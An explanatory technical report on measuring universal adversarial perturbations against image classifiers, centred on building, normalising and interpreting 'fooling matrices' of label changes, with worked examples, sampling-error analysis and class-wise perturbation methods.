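# Fooling matrices: finding which label pairs a universal adversarial perturbation exploits in an image classifier

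## What a universal perturbation is and what a fooling matrix records

A universal adversarial perturbation is a small pattern of pixel changes that, added unchanged to different images, alters an image classifier's predicted label for most of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, first showed that such patterns exist for deep neural networks. Researchers usually judge a pattern by its fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. A fooling matrix is a table with a row for each label the classifier gave before the perturbation was added and a column for each label it gave afterwards. Each cell records how often one label changed to another.

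### Logits and decision boundaries

A classifier receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, as a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, three per pixel for red, green and blue. From this list it computes one score, called a logit, for every label it can give. A last step usually converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the classifier predicts the label with the highest logit. ImageNet, the photograph collection on which researchers test most universal perturbations, has 1,000 labels, so a network trained on it produces 1,000 logits per image.

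Every possible image is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, and the classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary between two labels is the set of points where they tie for the highest logit. A change to an image alters the prediction only if it moves the image across a boundary.

The boundaries of a deep network are hard to picture, and Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, start from a simpler case, the linear classifier. Its logit for label i is fᵢ(x) = wᵢ · x + bᵢ: the classifier multiplies each number in the image x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Suppose that label i leads label j on some image. If no number in the image may change by more than a fixed amount, the smallest such amount that closes the gap is

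|fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₁,

where the denominator is the sum, over all 150,528 numbers, of the absolute difference between the two labels' weights. That sum can be large even when every term in it is tiny. If the weights for two labels differ by only 0.00001 at each position, moving every number by 10 in the right direction shifts the gap between the logits by about 15. Moving every number by 10 in a random direction typically shifts it by about 0.04, because the pushes cancel. The right direction is also the same for every image, since it depends on the weights of the two labels and not on x. Deep networks are not linear, but the example makes it less mysterious that a faint pattern could work on many pictures at once.

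### How small is small

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to alter a classifier's prediction while leaving the image looking the same to a person. Usually the attacker computes a new perturbation for each image. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one perturbation and adds it to every image.

To keep the altered image looking the same as the original, researchers limit the change's norm, a measure of its size. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, so a limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale means that no number can change by more than 10. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a big change in one spot if the rest are small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set the limits at 10 for l-infinity and 2,000 for l2. The average image in their test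 set has norms of about 250 and 50,000, so both limits are roughly 4% of the image's own norm. At 224 by 224 pixels, an l2 norm of 2,000 means a typical change of about 5 per number.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) report in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* that the l-infinity limit of 10 became the usual choice. Papers that rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 write this limit as 10/255.

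### The 2016 definition and algorithm

Write k(x) for the label that the classifier predicts on image x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a perturbation v universal if it meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ ≤ ξ
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition keeps the norm of v within the limit ξ. The second requires v to change the label of an image drawn at random from the natural images in question with probability at least 1 − δ, so δ is the largest share of images that may keep their original label. With δ = 0.2, v must fool at least 80% of the images. The fooling rate, which many papers call the fooling ratio, is this probability measured on a finite set of images.

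Both labels in that condition are predictions, so the image's true label does not matter. If a classifier mistakes a wolf for a husky and the perturbation changes the prediction to "wolf", the image counts as fooled even though the new prediction is correct. The fooling rate is therefore different from the loss in accuracy. Accuracy cannot fall by more percentage points than the fooling rate, because a correct prediction has to change to become wrong.

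To find such a v, the algorithm starts from a blank pattern and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it looks for the smallest extra push, in l2 length, that takes the already perturbed image over a decision boundary, and adds that push to v. Finding the exact smallest push is too hard in a deep network, so the algorithm uses DeepFool, an earlier method from the same group that approximates it. If the sum exceeds the size limit, the algorithm projects it back, replacing it with the nearest pattern within the limit. For l-infinity this means cutting every change larger than ξ down to ξ. A later push or projection can undo the effect on an earlier image, so the algorithm makes several passes and stops once the fooling rate on the training images reaches 1 − δ.

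This procedure does not set target labels for the images. Each push crosses whichever boundary is nearest at that moment, and the adversarial labels are a by-product. Shuffling the training images five ways gave five different perturbations for GoogLeNet, a 2014 network. The normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. A fooling matrix therefore describes a classifier under one particular perturbation, and another perturbation may give a different matrix for the same classifier.

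Later methods mostly drop the image-by-image search. They use gradients to adjust v so that it raises the classifier's average error over batches of images, measured against the classifier's own clean predictions. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DM-UAP, which also alters the network's weights and the training images slightly at each step to make the clean predictions harder to change, and optimises v against these harder cases.

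### How well it works

The table gives fooling rates on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which were not used to compute the perturbations. The first two columns of figures come from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and the last from DM-UAP. In the top row, the 2016 results are for CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, and the 2025 result is for AlexNet itself.

| Network | l2 limit 2,000 (2016) | l-infinity limit 10 (2016) | l-infinity limit 10 (2025) |
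|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet / AlexNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | – |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 98.4% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 92.9% |

For comparison, random patterns with an l2 norm of 2,000 fooled only 10% of the images. The 2016 algorithm computed its perturbations from 10,000 training images, ten per label. With 500 images, half the number of labels, it still fooled more than 30% of the validation set on GoogLeNet. DM-UAP reaches 88% on GoogLeNet with the same number of images.

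These figures vary a lot depending on who runs the method and how. In a second comparison in the 2025 paper, the 2016 algorithm reaches 55.0% on GoogLeNet and 57.4% on ResNet-152 at the same limit, far below the original results.

The networks in the table are all convolutional and date from 2015 or earlier. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, have since become a standard alternative. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) ran the 2016 algorithm against four vision transformers and several versions of the convolutional ResNet-50. The transformers' accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73–78% to 1–9%. They report accuracy, not fooling rates, but accuracy cannot drop by more than the fooling rate, so the perturbations must have fooled each transformer on at least 68% of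 the images. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained conventionally, with labels, fell from 76% to 14%.

So transformers can resist a particular attack, but they are still vulnerable to universal perturbations. Fast Feature Fool, a method designed for convolutional networks that uses no training images, lowered the transformers' accuracy by less than one percentage point in the same tests. Its three variants reduced the accuracy of one of the ResNets to 59%, 41% and 16%. A low fooling rate from one method is therefore weak evidence that a network resists universal perturbations in general.

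Perturbations computed on one network also fool others. The one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-19 fooled more than 53% of images on each of the other five networks. DM-UAP patterns computed on transformers fool between 40% and 55% of images, averaged over five older convolutional networks. A perturbation can even be more effective on another network than on the one it was computed on. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) describes a pattern computed only on GoogLeNet that was more effective on the larger ResNet-50.

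### What the fooling rate leaves out

Take an invented classifier with five labels and a test set in which it gives each label to 100 clean images. One perturbation turns every answer into "balloon":

| Clean label | cat | dog | lorry | bus | balloon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
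| balloon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Another swaps cats with dogs and lorries with buses, and leaves balloons alone:

| Clean label | cat | dog | lorry | bus | balloon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| balloon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Both patterns have a fooling rate of exactly 80%. Calculating the rate separately for each clean label does not distinguish them either, because both have a rate of 100% for the first four labels and zero for balloons. But they affect the classifier differently. The first adds enough evidence for one label to outweigh the content of any photograph. The effect of the second depends on what the picture shows, which suggests that the classifier tells cats from dogs by some feature that a faint pattern can reverse.

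Real perturbations tend to be of the first type. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew the label changes on GoogLeNet as a graph and found that most arrows led to a few dominant labels. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (Zhang, 2021) also describes a dominant label that emerges from the optimisation without being set in advance. Dominant labels can hide less frequent changes between particular pairs of labels, and a fooling rate does not show these pairs.

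Accuracy has the same limitation. Çağatan and colleagues found that one of their attacks, ASV, left all four transformers with an accuracy of 0.10%. The validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 labels, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would score exactly 0.10%. One that answered at random would score about the same, give or take 0.014 percentage points. The four identical values make a single label seem more likely, whether from the perturbation or from a numerical fault in the run, but the accuracies alone are not enough to confirm it. A fooling matrix would be, because a single label would fill one column and leave the others empty.

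In symbols, the cell Fᵢⱼ of a fooling matrix is the share of images with clean label i to which the classifier gives label j once someone has added the perturbation:

Fᵢⱼ = P( k(x + v) = j | k(x) = i ).

Each row adds up to 1. The diagonal cell Fᵢᵢ is the share of images with clean label i that kept that label. If pᵢ is the share of all images with clean label i, the fooling rate is 1 − Σ pᵢFᵢᵢ, which uses only the diagonal cells of the matrix. Another common measure, the targeted fooling ratio, is for attacks that aim at a chosen label t. The survey by Zhang and colleagues defines it as the share of perturbed images that receive the label t, which is Σ pᵢFᵢₜ, a weighted average of column t. A fooling matrix resembles a confusion matrix, except that it compares the classifier's predictions before and after the perturbation rather than comparing predictions with true labels.

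"Fooling matrix" is a descriptive name for this table, not an established term. For ImageNet the table has a million cells, so the 50,000 validation images can fill at most one in twenty, and a count of two or three images in a cell may be due to chance.

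## Building the matrix: what to count and how to normalise it

To build a fooling matrix, a researcher runs the classifier on the same images with and without the perturbation and counts the label changes. The meaning of these counts depends on which images are included, which label defines the rows and which total is used to normalise them.

### From predictions to counts

1. Choose images that played no part in computing the perturbation or in tuning the method.
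2. Run the classifier on each image and store the label with the highest logit. This is the clean label.
3. Add the perturbation to each image, cut any value below 0 or above 255 back to that range, and run the classifier again. The label with the highest logit is now the adversarial label.
4. For every pair of labels, count the images with clean label i and adversarial label j. Call this count Nᵢⱼ. Images that kept their label go on the diagonal.
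5. Divide the counts by a total.

Using images that weren't used to compute the perturbation matters most when it was computed from a small set. The fooling rates that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured on their 10,000 training images and on the validation set never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (Radji, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,000 images and a classifier with 20 labels. The algorithm reached a fooling rate of 56%, but the perturbation fooled only about 40% of the validation set, even though that set included the 1,000 images.

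Tuning also uses up images. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, computed each perturbation from 256 ImageNet validation images and used another 5,000 to choose settings such as which layer of the network to attack. That left 44,744 images for the final results.

A matrix also describes only one collection of images. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, computed a perturbation on images of bowel tissue and then added it to tumour images from a different archive. Accuracy still fell, by 16 to 52 percentage points depending on the model. A perturbation can lower accuracy on both collections while causing different label confusions in each, so results from a second collection belong in a second matrix.

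All the logits are worth storing, not just the top label, because the matrix does not distinguish an image whose clean label dropped to second place from one where it dropped to five-hundredth. For 50,000 images and 1,000 labels, two runs produce 100 million numbers, which fit in about 400 megabytes. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) measures the size of the drop with a fooling rate at rank K, which counts an image as fooled only if its clean label is no longer among the K highest. DeepFool, which perturbs each image separately, never pushed the clean label below third place on 10,000 images, while universal perturbations often pushed it much further down.

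Many researchers run these predictions and keep only the total. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) notes that many studies of attacks computed on one network and tried on another report how often the attacks succeed without examining which classes the images end up in.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has four labels, and the test set has 100 images with each clean label. These are the counts for an invented perturbation:

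| Clean label | cat | dog | truck | ship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 20 | 60 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| dog | 10 | 85 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| truck | 2 | 48 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| ship | 3 | 42 | 10 | 45 | 100 |

The diagonal holds 20 + 85 + 30 + 45 = 180 images that kept their label. The other 220 changed label, so the fooling rate is 220/400, or 55%. Of those 220 images, 150 became "dog", 39 "ship", 16 "truck" and 15 "cat".

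### Three ways to divide the counts

Let Nᵢ be the number of images with clean label i, N the number of all images and M the number of fooled images. Each total gives a different form of the matrix:

| Form | Cell | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Row shares | Fᵢⱼ = Nᵢⱼ / Nᵢ | How often does an image with clean label i become j? |
| Shares of all images | Aᵢⱼ = Nᵢⱼ / N | How much of the test set changed from i to j? |
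| Shares of fooled images | Cᵢⱼ = Nᵢⱼ / M, for i ≠ j | How many of the label changes were from i to j? |

Row shares are the Fᵢⱼ of the original definition and remain the standard form. Shares of all images add up to 1 over the whole table, so the fooling rate is one minus the sum of the diagonal:

fooling rate = 1 − Σ Aᵢᵢ = 1 − 180/400 = 55%.

Shares of fooled images leave the diagonal empty, since an image that kept its label was not fooled. For some cells of the example, the three forms give these values:

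| Change | Row share | Share of all images | Share of fooled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat to dog | 60% | 15% | 27.3% |
| truck to dog | 48% | 12% | 21.8% |
| truck to ship | 20% | 5% | 9.1% |
| ship to truck | 10% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

The three columns are proportional to each other here because every row has 100 images. With unequal rows, they would not be. If the test set had 700 images with the clean label "cat" and the row shares stayed the same, the perturbation would fool 700 of 1,000 images. The fooling rate would rise from 55% to 70%, and the change from cat to dog would make up 60% of all label changes, up from 27%, even though the classifier and the perturbation are the same.

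Real test sets can be this lopsided. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, attacked skin lesion classifiers. Of their 3,015 test images, 2,016 showed ordinary moles and 39 showed dermatofibromas, a kind of benign lump. Because the overall fooling rate depends mostly on moles, they divided each row of their tables by its own total. Another way to weight classes equally is to average the rates for each class, as *SAIPAS* (2025) does for radar images of military vehicles. In the example with 700 cats, that average would still be 55%.

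Shares of fooled images are useful for comparing where two perturbations send images when one is much stronger than the other, but they can also make a weak perturbation look strong. In *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Vadillo, Santana and Lozano tested universal perturbations on a classifier of spoken commands. One perturbation sent 94% of the clips it fooled to the label "left". But none of the ten perturbations in that experiment fooled more than 46.3% of the clips, so this one sent at most about 44% of all clips to "left".

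Dividing by the column total instead gives the share of images with a given adversarial label that came from each clean label. In the example, 235 images are labelled "dog" after the perturbation, and 60 of them (26%) were labelled "cat" before it. In *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) inferred clean labels from adversarial ones to undo attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image. On handwritten digits, they recovered the clean label from the adversarial label alone for 40% of the images, compared with 11% for a random guess. Column shares depend heavily on how many images of each class the test set contains, so they are a poor choice for describing what a perturbation does to a class.

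### Why the rows use clean labels

A fooling matrix is an example of what Anglin (2026) calls a disagreement matrix in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. A disagreement matrix compares two classifications of the same items without treating either as the truth, whereas a confusion matrix relies on true labels.

If the rows held true labels, the table would mix the perturbation's effects with the classifier's existing mistakes. The ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues attacked was 54% accurate on photographs of 365 kinds of scene, so 46% of the images would be off the diagonal before any perturbation. The problem is smaller for more accurate classifiers. Hirano and colleagues used true labels for their rows, with classifiers that averaged 98.4% accuracy on chest X-rays and 87.3% on skin lesions. Their X-ray tables would hardly change if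 the rows held clean labels instead, but in the skin lesion tables about one image in eight was in the wrong column before the perturbation was added.

True labels can also hide changes that the perturbation caused. Suppose that ten of the 100 images with clean label "cat" in the example actually show dogs, and that all ten are among the 60 that became "dog". With true labels in the rows, those ten images would be counted on the diagonal of the "dog" row, as if the perturbation had not changed their predictions.

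The two conventions are easy to confuse. Vadillo and colleagues describe their version of the row share as starting from an input whose ground truth is i, but their formula selects inputs that the classifier predicts as i. The difference does not affect their table of adversarial labels, because the table includes only clips that the classifier initially classified correctly.

Clean labels also let a researcher build a fooling matrix from any large collection of suitable pictures, because nobody has to label them. However, the "cat" row then describes images that the classifier classifies as cats, and some of those may show something else. Where this matters, for instance in an argument about how similar cats and dogs look, it helps to build a second matrix from only the correctly classified images, since their clean and true labels are the same.

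### Fooling rate and attack success rate

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of a fooling rate, or alongside it. This is usually defined as the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that counting only correctly classified images separates the effect of the attack from the errors the classifier makes without one.

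In the example with ten mislabelled dogs, the fooling rate is still 220/400, or 55%. The attack success rate is 210/390, or 53.8%, because it leaves the ten dogs out of both the numerator and the denominator. Accuracy falls by 50 points, from 97.5% to 47.5%, because the perturbation corrects those ten errors but creates 210 new ones.

The gap can be larger in practice. Kuvshinova and colleagues report both rates for the same perturbations on nine networks, including these four:

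| Network | Fooling rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| ViT base | 52.5% | 46.8% |
| DeiT base | 43.4% | 36.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 15.2% | 9.7% |

The fooling rate is higher on all nine, so the perturbations must have changed the label more often on images the network had already misclassified. This is probably because many of those images lie close to a decision boundary, where a small change is enough to cross it. When a perturbation is weak, such images can account for a large part of the off-diagonal counts. For EfficientNet-B3, a matrix of all images could look quite different from a matrix of only the correctly classified ones.

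You can't tell from a rate's name how a paper calculates it, so the only safe comparison is between formulas. *SAIPAS* cites the 2016 paper on universal perturbations for the term "fooling rate" but counts only correctly classified images. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) defines the fooling rate by comparing predictions before and after the attack, as this report does.

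Success rates for a chosen target label need a further correction, because some images have that label before they are perturbed. Hirano and colleagues point out that, without any perturbation, their classifiers gave the label "mole" to about 65% of skin lesion images and each of the two X-ray labels to about 50% of X-ray images. In the four-label example, 235 of 400 perturbed images, or 59%, have the label "dog", but 100 images had it before the perturbation. Of the other 300, the perturbation changed 150 to "dog", so the corrected share is 50%. Vadillo and colleagues use this corrected share when they set a formal threshold for calling a label dominant.

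### Sampling error

A fooling rate measured on 50,000 images has a standard error of at most 0.22 percentage points, where the standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited images would give. Estimates for single cells are far less precise. ImageNet has 50 validation images per true label, so a typical row of the matrix has about 50 images spread over 1,000 cells. Rows for labels that the classifier rarely predicts have fewer.

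For a cell with observed share p in a row of n images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.1 and n = 50, the standard error is 0.042, or about 4 percentage points. Here n is the number of images in the row, not in the whole test set. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, make the same argument about language-model benchmarks. When a large benchmark is made up of small sub-tasks, each sub-task is a small sample and needs its own error bars.

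The usual 95% interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It breaks down for small counts, which is what most cells contain. If a cell is empty, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the change could never happen. The Wilson interval avoids this. Its midpoint is roughly the share that the row would have with four more images, two in the cell and two outside it. For a row of 50 images, the two methods give:

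| Images in the cell | Share | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 2 | 4% | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.7% to 18.3% | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 25 | 50% | 36.1% to 63.9% | 36.6% to 63.4% |

Even when a cell is empty, the label change it represents could still affect one image in fifteen. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 observations, so they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Anglin also found that the usual interval was among the least accurate when samples are small or shares are close to 0 or 1.

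Intervals do not solve the problem of choice. Suppose that a label has a true share of 4% in every row, with no special link to any clean label. In rows of 50 images, chance alone will put five or more images in its cell in about 49 rows out of 1,000. Someone who searches that column for large cells will find 49 apparent label pairs with shares of at least 10%, and none of them will be real. (Separating real pairs from a label's general pull takes a comparison with the rest of the column as well.)

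A simple protection is to split the images, look for large cells in one half and estimate their size in the other. Li and colleagues split their data this way, using 18,250 images to learn the pattern of label changes and 18,250 to test it. Splitting leaves even fewer images in each row, so it works best with one of the following remedies.

The most direct remedy is to use more images. A 10% cell has a standard error of 1 percentage point when its row contains 900 images. ImageNet's training set has 1.28 million images, or about 1,280 per label, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.8 points. However, the classifier was trained on those images, so its predictions for them may be harder to change than its predictions for new images. It would be sensible to check that the fooling rates on training and validation images agree before relying on the larger matrix.

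Grouping labels gives each row more images without requiring a larger dataset. Mopuri and colleagues note that about 12% of ImageNet's categories are dogs. Merging some 120 breeds into a single row would give it about 6,000 validation images, and a 10% cell would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of meaning, is a natural basis for the groups. Mopuri and colleagues use it to score how close two labels are, and in one of their measures they count a change as fooling only if the labels are far enough apart.

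Grouping changes the question, however. If the four labels in the worked example become "animal" and "vehicle", the matrix is:

| Clean group | animal | vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 175 | 25 |
| vehicle | 95 | 105 |

Grouping lowers the fooling rate from 55% to 30% because it moves the 100 label changes within a group, including the 60 from cat to dog, onto the diagonal. The grouped table shows that vehicle labels change to animal labels more often than the reverse, but it can't show anything about cats and dogs. The groups should be chosen before anyone looks at the full matrix, since drawing them around its largest cells would bring back the problem of choice.

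### Controls: noise and repeated perturbations

Some images change label under almost any disturbance. To find out how many, researchers add random noise of the same size as the perturbation. With Inception V3, a common convolutional network, Hirano and colleagues measured these fooling rates for perturbations with a limited l2 norm:

| Images | Universal perturbation | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
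| Skin lesions | 92.2% | 14.1% |
| Retinal scans | 70.2% | 1.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 81.7% | 2.4% |

The noise level differs by a factor of 14 between kinds of image, so a figure from another dataset can't replace running the control. For a fooling matrix, the control should be a whole matrix, not just a rate. If random noise turned 15 of the 100 trucks in the worked example into ships, the 20 that changed under the universal perturbation would be little evidence that the perturbation has any special effect.

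Random noise can stay within the same l-infinity limit as a perturbation and still have a smaller l2 norm. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) uses noise with values drawn at random between −10 and 10, which respects the common l-infinity limit. But optimised perturbations tend to have many values at the limit itself, and Wang and colleagues show peaks at both ends of the range in theirs. If every value were +10 or −10, noise drawn uniformly between those limits would have only 58% of the perturbation's l2 norm. Shuffling the perturbation's own values among the pixels gives a fairer control, because it keeps every norm the same and changes only their arrangement.

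Noise of equal norm often fools so few images that the off-diagonal cells of its matrix are nearly empty. An additional control is to increase the noise until it fools as many images as the perturbation does, and then compare which labels the images receive. This may take much stronger noise. In Radji's experiment, the universal perturbation fooled 40% of the images at an l2 norm of 2,000, while random noise needed a norm of 10,000. Noise that strong visibly changes the images, so this control is only suitable for comparing patterns of label changes, not for judging how effective the perturbation is.

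Noise controls don't show whether another universal perturbation for the same classifier would produce a similar matrix. Vadillo and colleagues computed ten perturbations with the same algorithm and settings. The share of fooled clips classified as "left" ranged from 3% to 94%. In one run, 91% were classified as "unknown", the label for words outside the classifier's vocabulary, and in another, 92% were classified as "up". A matrix from any single run would have misrepresented the classifier.

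It is therefore better to compute several perturbations independently, build a matrix for each and report the average and range of every cell that matters. Fifty images under ten perturbations give 500 predictions, but these are not independent, because an image fooled by one perturbation will probably be fooled by others. Bowyer and colleagues show that error bars which ignore this kind of clustering are too small. Variation between perturbations and variation between images need separate estimates, and whichever adds more uncertainty limits how reliable a cell is.

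## Reading the rows: class-wise perturbations and the classes that resist

Each row of a fooling matrix has its own fooling rate, 1 − Fᵢᵢ, the share of images with clean label i whose label the perturbation changes. In the earlier example with four labels, the overall rate of 55% is the average of 80% for cats, 15% for dogs, 70% for trucks and 55% for ships.

Real classifiers have uneven rows too. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. A single universal perturbation with an l-infinity limit of 8 cut the network's accuracy from 94.9% to 20.9%. Accuracy fell for every class except "bird", probably because "bird" was the dominant label, and a perturbation that pushes images towards a label rarely moves images that already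 have it.

A low fooling rate in a row may reflect the direction of the perturbation rather than the robustness of the class. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to compute a separate perturbation for each class.

### One matrix for each perturbation

Benz and colleagues define a class-wise perturbation as a single pattern, within the size limit, that changes the prediction for most images with true label c. Gupta and colleagues use nearly the same definition. Both definitions select images by true label, so their classes match the rows of a fooling matrix only to the extent that the classifier is accurate.

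Some authors call a class-wise perturbation simply "universal". *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) defines a universal perturbation as one shared by a collection of images from a single class. The paper's success rate counts every image the classifier gets wrong under the perturbation, including any it already got wrong without it.

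A classifier with K classes has K class-wise perturbations, and a researcher can add each of them to the whole test set. The result is K fooling matrices. Here are all three for an invented classifier with three labels, in percentages of each row:

| Perturbation made for | Clean label | cat | dog | truck | Row used in composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | 10 | 80 | 10 | yes |
| cat | dog | 5 | 85 | 10 | |
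| cat | truck | 5 | 60 | 35 | |
| dog | cat | 80 | 5 | 15 | |
| dog | dog | 75 | 10 | 15 | yes |
| dog | truck | 50 | 10 | 40 | |
| truck | cat | 60 | 35 | 5 | |
| truck | dog | 20 | 75 | 5 | |
| truck | truck | 50 | 40 | 10 | yes |

A composite matrix can show a pattern that no single perturbation produces if it takes the cat row from the perturbation for cats, the dog row from the perturbation for dogs and so on. Here, the composite has a fooling rate of 90% in every row and seems to show cats and dogs swapping labels, though none of the three perturbations swaps them. The one for cats pulls all images towards "dog" and leaves the predictions for 85% of dogs unchanged, while the one for dogs pulls all images towards "cat". With 100 images per label, the three perturbations have overall fooling rates of 57%, 57% and 52%.

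The columns of a composite are just as misleading, because they can hide a dominant label or several different ones. In this composite, "cat" and "dog" receive almost the same number of images, 135 and 130, although "dog" receives 225 of the 300 images under the perturbation for cats.

A composite describes how easily an attacker who already knows the class of each image can change its label. It also takes only 50,000 predictions on the ImageNet validation set, while the 1,000 full matrices would take 50 million. The fooling rates that Gupta and colleagues report are averages over the rows of a composite.

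### A formula for class-wise perturbations

Gupta and colleagues compute their perturbations directly from a network's weights, without training images or step-by-step optimisation. They start from the linear classifier, in which label i has the weights wᵢ. Suppose that the classifier gives an image the label l, and that t is the rival label whose boundary is closest. The best perturbation with an l-infinity limit of ε is

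Δx = ε · sign(wₜ − wₗ),

where "sign" replaces every positive number with +1 and every negative number with −1. Each number in the image moves by the full ε in whichever direction favours t over l.

This perturbation still depends on the image, because the closest rival differs between images. Gupta and colleagues therefore replace the closest rival's weights with the average weights of all the other labels. They then try to push the logit of label l below the average of the other logits, which would change the prediction because at least one other logit would have to be higher.

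A deep network does not have one set of weights per label, because it alternates linear layers with non-linear steps. Gupta and colleagues make a second copy of the network without its activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers. They also replace max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, with an average. The copy is a linear classifier, Ux + b, and row uⱼ of the matrix U holds its weights for label j. The perturbation for class j is then

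Δxⱼ = ε · sign( Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢ / (K − 1) − uⱼ ).

The expression in brackets has the same sign as ū − uⱼ, where ū is the average of all K rows, so the formula simplifies to ε · sign(ū − uⱼ). The differences ū − uⱼ add up to zero over the K labels, so at any pixel where the weights differ between classes, the formula raises the value for some classes and lowers it for others. It therefore can't give the same pattern for every class.

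The formula also gives a reason to expect the perturbation for one class to affect others. In the linear copy, the perturbation for class j changes the logit of label i by ε uᵢ · sign(ū − uⱼ), which does not depend on the image. Whether an image changes label therefore depends only on how far the logit of its clean label was ahead of the others.

To find U, Gupta and colleagues feed the linear copy a random input and compute the gradient of each logit. A linear function has the same gradient at every input, so one backward pass per label is enough, and the calculation takes seconds.

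At the usual limit of 10, the method reached these fooling rates on ImageNet networks:

| Network | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| VGG-F | 51.7% |
| CaffeNet | 47.3% |
| VGG-16 | 46.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 33.8% |

Random perturbations fooled 8–10%. The rates were 51.75% on CIFAR-10 and 87.49% on MNIST (handwritten digits), but with looser limits of 16 for CIFAR-10 and the equivalent of about 77 for MNIST. The formula trades a lot of strength for speed. On VGG-16, it fools fewer than half as many images as DM-UAP, even though it is given the class.

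To see where the strength goes, Gupta and colleagues introduced their approximations one at a time:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the closest rival, computed for each image | 97.47% | 97.45% | 99.43% |
| Towards the average of the other labels, computed for each image | 81.45% | 83.89% | 96.23% |
| The same, computed from the linear copy for each class | 87.49% | 51.75% | 46.00% |

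Averaging the rivals lowers the fooling rate by 14 to 16 percentage points with ten labels but by only 3 on ImageNet. The last step lowers it by 32 points on CIFAR-10 and 50 on VGG-16. Because that step both removes the non-linear steps and stops fitting the perturbation to each image, the table doesn't show how much of the drop comes from treating the network as linear. On MNIST the last step raised the rate by 6 points, which is consistent with a separate test in which Gupta and colleagues found that many of that network's decision boundaries are nearly flat.

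Perturbations computed from another network's linear copy can fool a network more often than those computed from its own. Perturbations that Gupta and colleagues computed from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 48.1% of images, slightly more than the 46.0% for perturbations from VGG-16 itself.

### Effects on other classes

Benz and colleagues optimised a separate perturbation for each class of CIFAR-10 and lowered the accuracy of every class to about 10% or less, including "bird". They report that these perturbations still fool the classifier very effectively on images of other classes.

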